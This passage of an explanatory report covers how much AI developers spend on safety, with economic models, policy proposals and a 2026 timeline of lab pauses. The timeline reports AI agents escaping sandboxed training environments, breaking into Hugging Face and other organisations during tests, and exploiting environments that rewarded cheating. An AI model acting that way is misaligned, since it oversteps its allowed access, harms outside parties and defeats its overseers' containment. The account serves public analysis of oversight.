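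Now suppose the theft would cost society as a whole $10 billion, including the developer's $1 billion. The best budget for society is $90 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 1 percent. This is about $68 million more than the best budget for the developer alone, because of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Spending the extra $68 million would reduce society's expected loss by $216 million, but the developer would save only about $22 million, which on its own would not justify the spending.

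The result depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured for the theft of model weights:

| Spending that halves the risk | Best budget for the developer | Best budget for society |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9 million | $31 million |
| $10 million | $21.6 million | $90 million |
| $100 million | Nothing | $216 million |

In the last row, security is so expensive that the developer is better off accepting the risk, but the public would want it to spend more than in either of the other cases. The most expensive protections against state hackers may be an example.

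Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad classes of formula, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model. The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended this limit to any formula in which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. In the example, the limit is $37 million for the developer and $368 million for society, and both best budgets are well below it.

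The limit does not always hold for protections that work only when complete. If an isolated network costing $99 million removed the whole 10 percent risk, and a half-built one removed none of it, the developer should spend the full $99 million, or 99 percent of its expected loss. The 37 percent figure is also a maximum, so a company that used it as a target would usually spend more than is best for the company itself.

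### What competition does to safety

The Gordon-Loeb calculation leaves out competitors. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

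Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases.

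With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Every team's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about where they stand. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, and it has more reason to take that risk than a leader that knows nothing about its position.

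Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks with safety, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the teams in the model choose their safety level once and race to a single finish, whereas real developers release one AI system after another, learn from their failures and can change course. The damage in the model comes from information about capability, so the model gives no reason to keep safety budgets secret. A report on how a developer divides all its compute would be harder to judge, because it would also reveal something about the developer's capability work.

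A more recent working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, finds that firms can expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

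### How cooperation changes the payoffs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts that competition can reduce safety but argues that companies and others can change what each company gains by cutting it. The table illustrates this argument with invented numbers for one company's payoff. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival invests in safety | Rival cuts safety |
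|---|---|---|
| Company invests in safety | 10 | −4 |
| Company cuts safety | 12 | 0 |

Each company does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does, so both cut it and each gets 0 instead of the 10 it would get if both invested. If customers or regulators reduce the payoff from being the only one to cut safety from 12 to 8, investing becomes worthwhile for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to invest too. If a company that invests alone also loses only 1 instead of 4, any chance above one-third is enough.

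Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, and note that this trust can build or collapse quickly as companies respond to each other. They say cooperation is also more likely when companies gain more if everyone invests, a company that invests alone loses less, a company that cheats gains less, and the result is worse if everyone cuts safety.

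They also doubt that being first is always worth much. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and work under clearer rules. Evidence from other industries suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, though that may not hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Cheap safety measures make cooperation easier because a company that adopts them alone loses little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that proposed safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. With that added cost, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as its best Chinese rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large. This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would make America lose the race, but it doesn't cover moving a quarter of a developer's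 compute to safety or pausing its largest training run.

Cooperation may also require enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation schemes in the US nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can back it with meaningful sanctions.

### Gan's model of safety compute

Gan models a single developer and a regulator instead of racing teams, and asks how much of the developer's compute should go to safety, when, and at whose expense. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. Compute doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. Each month of using a powerful model adds some danger, as does each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the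 same proportion.

Half of that knowledge comes without extra compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from the developer's services during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Gan then compares ways of using that allowance, starting from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed:

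| Policy | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| Constant safety share, taken from customers | 14.8 percent | 58 percent |
| More safety early, taken from customers | More than a third at first, later 5 percent | 51 percent |

Early safety work is especially worthwhile in this model because taking compute from customers hurts them less while compute is scarce and models are weaker, and because the resulting knowledge protects every later step.

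The same approach reduces a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent. In both cases, the total of the monthly risks falls by almost half and only the starting point differs, so this result isn't separate evidence that the policy works.

Taking the compute from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it delays both the finished AI and the release of research chips to customers. Which source is cheaper depends on how much of the developer's compute customers could use after the takeoff. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, Gan's threshold, delay is expensive and the compute should come from customers. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

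The choice also depends on how much of a company's compute already goes to research. If the share is above 64 percent, taking compute from research delays it so little that research should give some up for safety, no matter how much compute customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. That is a reasonable reading of the accounts, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

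Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and this matters most for the falls in catastrophe probability. Gan chose a productivity value that would make a 12-month pause at the start reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Both percentages come from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The value implies that safety research using 5 percent of compute halves all later danger about every eight months, which is very fast for a field without an agreed measure of danger.

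The threshold also depends on this value, but less strongly. It rises to 65 percent if safety research is twice as productive and falls to 38 percent if it is a tenth as productive. The advice to do safety work early is more robust, because under Gan's other assumptions it could be wrong only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the takeoff.

The results are much worse under less favorable assumptions. Gan tried a case in which safety research is weak, applies poorly to stronger models, and speeds up capability. A constant allocation chosen without knowing this left a 98 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), reports a probability as low as 8 percent, but this is at the limit of its assumed productivity, and customers lose all the value they would have received over two years.

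### Proposals for how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the largest figure, by treating AI risk like any other threat to life. US government agencies are willing to pay roughly $10 million to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

Jones, an economist at Stanford University, calculates the best ratio of spending on risk reduction to other consumption by multiplying three quantities: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the ratio is 1.8 percent.

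In the main case of Jones's full model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million runs with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent. The best amount was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in another 33 percent. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

Jones gives no weight to future generations and assumes only a 1 percent risk of extinction, below the median estimates of 5 or 10 percent that AI researchers gave in a large survey. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

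The weak premise is that spending reduces the risk. In the main case, Jones assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If it removed only a tenth of that part, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones varies this effectiveness from 0 to 99 percent but has no data to show which values are likely, so finding the spending justified in 65 percent of runs doesn't mean there is a 65 percent chance that it is justified.

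Jones also calculates how much a country should spend, not how much would be profitable for a company. A 1 percent risk of death for about 340 million Americans, with each life valued at $10 million, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and Askell and colleagues warn that this may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and published in Science in 2024, proposes a simpler rule. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper describes that share as comparable to funding for capability work, so it reflects a judgment about priorities rather than an estimate of returns. The third also covers work such as testing for dangerous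 abilities and defending against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks, so a company could meet the target while spending much less than a third on alignment research.

The AI Futures Project wants the American government to set minimum shares of all compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. That would leave 5 percent for capability research. By Gan's square-root rule, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would slow progress to about a third of its previous pace. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent and rise if it seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

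This proposal assumes that the United States has enough of a lead over China to slow down. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The benefit also depends on the same 75 and 40 percent estimates that Gan uses. The group sees a weakness in fixed shares, because most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still relatively weak, when time is least valuable.

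It would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, such as 1 percent per company per month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, so this limit is less strict than it sounds. Three companies at the limit would together create a risk of about 30 percent over the year.

The proposals look more alike when expressed with the same denominator. This table assumes that R&D takes 60 percent of compute unless the proposal implies another figure, and it treats the share of budgets proposed by Bengio and colleagues as a share of compute.

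| Allocation | Safety share of R&D compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Gan's constant share | 23 percent | 14.8 percent |
| Bengio and colleagues' minimum | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| AI Futures Project's trial range | 8 to 33 percent | 5 to 20 percent |
| AI Futures Project's later minimum | 83 percent | 25 percent |

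All of these figures except the low end of the trial range are several times what Anthropic reported. But they don't confirm one another, because Gan and the AI Futures Project share their main risk estimates, and Bengio and colleagues didn't calculate theirs.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would not set a share in advance. They would define when automated AI research becomes dangerous and move resources to safer work only if a company crossed that line. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and want preparations that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears. This avoids spending on a threat that may not exist, but it relies on someone noticing the danger in time and acting on it.

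### Does more spending reduce harm?

No study has measured how the probability of an AI catastrophe changes with safety spending. Because no such catastrophe has happened, researchers can't count how often different budgets prevented one. Jones assumes a range of effects, Gan works backward from a guess about a pause, and Bengio and colleagues say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

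The evidence is better for particular protections against smaller failures, such as the OpenAI monitoring that caught a model's unauthorized internet access in September 2026. A developer could learn more by applying a new protection to a random half of similar jobs and comparing how often models break the rules in each half. Repeating the test at several levels of spending would give a rough estimate of α, at least for that protection. But the developer would still learn little about how well the protection would work on a future model able to hide its behavior.

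Whether the field could use much more money depends on what the money buys. Developers can quickly expand compute for monitoring, since checking more of their models' activity doesn't require finding new researchers. Outside grants could also grow somewhat, since the Alignment Project shortlisted more proposals than it funded. Alignment research is harder to expand because people with good ideas and experience are scarce, though AI agents may ease that shortage.

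A sudden increase would therefore probably achieve less per dollar than a gradual one. Gan's best schedule gives safety more than a third of compute from the start, about seven times its previous share, and assumes that researchers would have worthwhile experiments ready to run. Jones's $310 billion a year would pay for 620,000 people at $500,000 each, far more than the field could train in a few years, so most of it would have to go to computing, security, public defenses or compensation for slowing AI down.

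### Safety work that speeds up capability

Some extra safety spending might make matters worse, because techniques that make models more reliable can also make them more capable. The AI Futures Project includes this effect in its forecasts. It assumes that safety research using 25 percent of compute would advance capability as much as another 5 percent used directly for capability research.

The damage depends on where the safety compute comes from. In Gan's starting point, half of compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. If a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, the square-root rule implies that moving 10 percentage points of compute from serving customers to safety would speed up capability progress by about 2 percent. Moving them from capability research instead would slow it by about 8 percent. The objection is therefore strong against safety programs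 that leave capability research untouched, but much weaker against those that replace some of it.

Gan finds that this side effect also makes it harder to choose a budget in advance. Without the side effect, a constant allocation chosen before anyone knew how productive safety research was came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant allocation chosen with that knowledge. With it, the gap could reach 5.9 points at the main budget. This is partly because safety work that also improves models delays progress less and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew about the benefit could have required more safety work.

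The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their required safety research. A company that used the compute meant for this research to improve capabilities would then pay for the work alone but share the results with its competitors, so it would have much less reason to disguise capability research as safety research. But safety researchers might avoid working with the company's most advanced methods for fear of revealing them, and any capability advance they published would speed up every other developer.

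## What has moved budgets in practice

Economic models can be used to estimate what a company should spend on safety, but not to find out what makes companies actually spend it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, reassigned engineers and held back products, and gave public reasons. Those reasons are useful evidence, but companies prefer explanations that reflect well on them, and several pressures arrived within weeks of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

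### The sequence of 2026

| Date | Event | What moved | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic starts a company-wide security effort | About 150 product engineers, some researchers, most work on new features | Its exposure was growing faster than its defenses |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Containing the models |
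| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Training time, engineering work, computing power for monitoring | The breach, a new model's hacking ability, fast progress in research |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses pauses of its own | Several weeks of higher-risk training, some security tests | Time to build monitoring and stronger test environments |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Nothing that either company linked to the resignation | None |
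| September 11–12 | Sam Altman and Dario Amodei raise a slower pace | Access for outside evaluators at Anthropic, but no stated budget | For Amodei, AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face breach |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Training time | Agents in training had reached the internet |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | The model fell short of its safety standard |
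| November 30 | Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks of training time, more than 100 employees | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security work before the summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the transfer to early April, when the company judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer in a story about the incidents, which makes it look like a response to them. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent three months on security, that would be about 38 person-years of work, or about $19 million at an assumed $500,000 per person per year.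 Anthropic could have lost more than that from the product features it did not release.

In the same month, Anthropic put a freeze of about a month on changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and put those back only after fixing them. No public incident had forced either step.

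### Incidents

Incidents seem the most likely cause of shifts in resources at OpenAI. The company immediately stopped risky research jobs after the Hugging Face breach, and it's hard to explain that decision by anything else.

The two-week pause is harder to attribute. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), though it said the breach had shown how urgent they were. The other reason was Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Astra having "critical" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for catastrophic risks. Fortune had reported in July that the policy committed OpenAI to "halt further development" at the critical level until it had specified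 adequate safeguards. Outside experts were already asking then whether the models behind the breach had reached that level.

So a written rule and a test result may have mattered as much as the breach. But on August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If it was already over, it had begun by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. TechSpot notes that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started, and wonders how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders on August 10 influenced it. OpenAI had already announced the delay to Astra by then, so the threat can't explain that decision. Congress was paying attention, though. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes growing efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

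OpenAI paused training in September because a system of agents got out of a supposedly sealed training environment and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging. It used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses, and they found flaws in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access. When training resumed, OpenAI began cutting off that access for its most capable models.

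An incident at one developer can also lead another to shift resources. Because of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic examined 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations during them. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's and Meta's models also hacked other companies, but it mentions no pause at either developer. Google and Meta may have made changes without announcing them. The cases also differed in severity. Google's Gemini guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in two others, while OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw. Google's cases happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after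 The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Incidents that stay private put much less pressure on a company's executives, though they can still worry its engineers.

Anthropic's November delay fits this pattern less well. Amodei, its chief executive, ruled out both an incident and a credible concern that one had occurred. But he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's breach was one of two things that had convinced him AI must slow down, and that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to them. Both statements can be true, because an incident at another company had already changed his view of the risk. His other reason was that AI was speeding up its own development. In November, shortly before the delay, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025.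 Only the timing connects this estimate to the delay.

### Employees

Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. His resignation thread had reached 100 million people by September 10, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and had 169 million views three days later, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

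The companies' leaders soon spoke up too. Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation and said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Coxon didn't start the shift, though the order of events suggests the resignation had an influence. Both companies had already paused some training. On August 31 Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate the pace of AI development "as soon as possible", and many of its employees had signed a similar letter. The resignation may have hastened Amodei's essay or won it a larger audience, but it's much harder to connect the resignation to a budget. In the essay, Amodei promised access for outside evaluators and, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei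 explains why we must slow the pace*, named areas such as alignment and testing that would get more resources under a slower pace, but he gave no amounts.

Coxon's own account suggests why resignations might have limited effect inside a company. In posts described in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers privately share his fears. He thought Anthropic understood the risks but felt compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise win. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders learned little from his warning, and its main effect would be on the public, politicians and other companies.

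There is better evidence for the influence of researchers who raise concerns before a launch. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers objected. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company needed to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, normally a good time to have a new product. AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the same day as the conference, so politics may have made caution more attractive.

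### Business customers and investors

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that customers sometimes reward responsible practices, which pushes other companies to copy them. This is plausible, since businesses have good reason to avoid agents that might break into someone else's network. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named customer demand as a reason for any of the 2026 pauses.

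By contrast, one very large customer wanted weaker safeguards. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to roll back its safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Anthropic refused and then rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. Consumers may have been rewarding the refusal or simply responding to the news coverage, and downloads don't measure how many people became paying customers.

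Ordinary demand can compete with safety work for computing power, even when customers have no objection to that work. In September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. When chips are that scarce, a safety experiment may use computing power that the company could have sold the same day.

Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest share offering on record. Its value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, a fall of about 35 percent. Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days after the listing, so public investors had a chance to react. Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent at $99 around the time of the news, HuffPost Greece reported, citing the Financial Times.

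That rise is weak evidence that investors wanted the delay, because many other things move a newly listed share. But it is some evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish safety decisions. A harder test will come when Anthropic reports results for a period in which customers would otherwise have had the new model. Until then, investors can approve of the delay in principle without seeing how much money it cost the company.

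### Insurers and lawsuits

Insurers could in principle reward safety by charging careful companies less, but only if they are willing to sell the cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A developer without cover bears more of its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it also loses the insurer's inspections and any discount for good safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited insurance as a reason for its 2026 decisions.

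Lawsuits are more closely connected to product safety. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it introduced in September. The lawsuit probably added urgency, but the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish its effect from that of press coverage and public anger.

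Courts are less likely to have caused the pauses of 2026. Damages usually depend on harm that has already happened, and Amodei described the economic damage from the Hugging Face breach as minimal. He worried that a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. A company that prepares only for the claims it can currently expect would spend very little on that risk.

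Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in thezvi that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own, because no company can pay out more than it is worth.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety budgets directly. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a developer's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources, including computing power, must be "appropriate" to the risks of the developer's models, but the code sets no minimum. Developers that give safety 2 percent and 20 percent of their research compute could both claim to comply, and a regulator would have to show that the lower figure was too little for that company's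 models.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act and show in another way that they do.

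On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

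California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure rather than resources. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a very small sum for a large developer. New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

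California's law could still affect budgets because it turns a company's published promises into legal duties, so a developer that promises tests in its framework has to pay for them. But companies decide what to put in that framework. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the scaling policy it uses for its own decisions. OpenAI also covers the California and EU rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. A promise to halt development is harder to enforce if it appears only in a company's voluntary policy.

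OpenAI's legal framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so the risks that led to shifts in resources in 2026 were partly outside the framework's usual scope. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a legal order as a reason for pausing. They may have wanted to prevent stricter laws, but that is a different pressure from having to comply with existing ones.

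### Competition, cost-cutting and the earlier layoffs

Competition had its clearest effect in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The Pentagon was threatening Anthropic's contract at the time, but the two matters were otherwise unconnected, and the company refused the Pentagon's demands. Chris Painter of METR read the new policy as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with models' abilities.

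A safety researcher had predicted something similar two years earlier, saying in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that voluntary promises work for a while, until companies approach human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over. Events in the rest of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Anthropic still moved engineers to security in April and delayed a model in November, though no binding rule required it to. OpenAI kept its written commitment to halt at the critical level, but began releasing Astra in early September, about a month after it had first warned of critical hacking ability, according to Fortune. Competition seems to have deterred the companies from long or open-ended stops more than from stopping at all.

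Ethics and trust teams had much less protection between 2022 and 2024, when technology companies were cutting costs to satisfy investors while rushing to release AI products. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the number of trust and safety engineers at the company fell from 279 to 55 by the following May, according to figures Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained from the company. Its debts and falling advertising revenue created pressure to save money, but public shareholders weren't the cause, because Musk had taken the company private.

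Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to around seven in a reorganization in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which a Microsoft executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than exists for most layoffs. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

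The work continued at some companies. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI and reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. Meta's specialists were closer to the products they were meant to improve but no longer had their own team. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

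The 2026 shift hasn't clearly restored what those teams lost. Anthropic moved some engineers to privacy in April, but most of the resources that it and OpenAI described went to security, monitoring and alignment. The new safety budgets seem to include little for the fairness and content moderation work that people were doing in 2022.

### Are the calls for regulation self-serving?

Amodei has acknowledged accusations of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw his September essay as marketing for the coming share sale. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejected a similar charge about an earlier essay and saw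 Amodei as someone who felt obliged to describe what he expected. But a sincere executive can still propose rules that protect his company.

Amodei's argument partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leaders, including Anthropic, keep their lead. This also makes an agreement possible, since few leaders would accept a rule that let a rival overtake them.

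Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't. Amodei's proposal is a better defense, because under it regulators could block Anthropic's own models, states could pass stricter rules, and injured people could still sue. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for these terms. An exemption for small developers, like the one in California's law, would also weaken the charge that safety rules keep newcomers out.

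Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argues that the companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race they now use as an excuse. The charge fits the industry better than it fits Amodei, who testified to the Senate in 2023 and opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September that companies could pace AI safely on their own, which is much closer to the position Tegmark criticizes.

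### A lasting change or a reaction that fades

The evidence for a lasting change is in new procedures and equipment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Its research systems have new barriers between models and the internet that would take deliberate work to remove. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Steps like these can continue after public attention moves on, because employees no longer have to argue for them with each new model.

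The reaction may also have been temporary. Anthropic's April transfers were temporary, and most of the reinforcement learning it paused after July had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI's September pause was over in October. Gizmodo accused both companies of paying lip service to global rules while continuing their own development. Mowshowitz reports that outside evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

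A short pause can still be a success. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however many weeks that takes. By that measure, the companies should resume once the work is done, and the worry is that market pressure will lower the standard or cut the work short. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. An extension would be strong evidence of a lasting change, because Anthropic would be giving up more time as a public company with no incident of its own to justify it. An on-time start would be harder to interpret, since the safety work might be finished.

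## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than people. Within a year it had broken up the team it created for the work, and people close to the team said the team had received only a small part of the promised compute. OpenAI says the promise still stands. It runs until July 2027, and its wording is loose enough that OpenAI could keep it without giving the team what its members expected.

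### The wording

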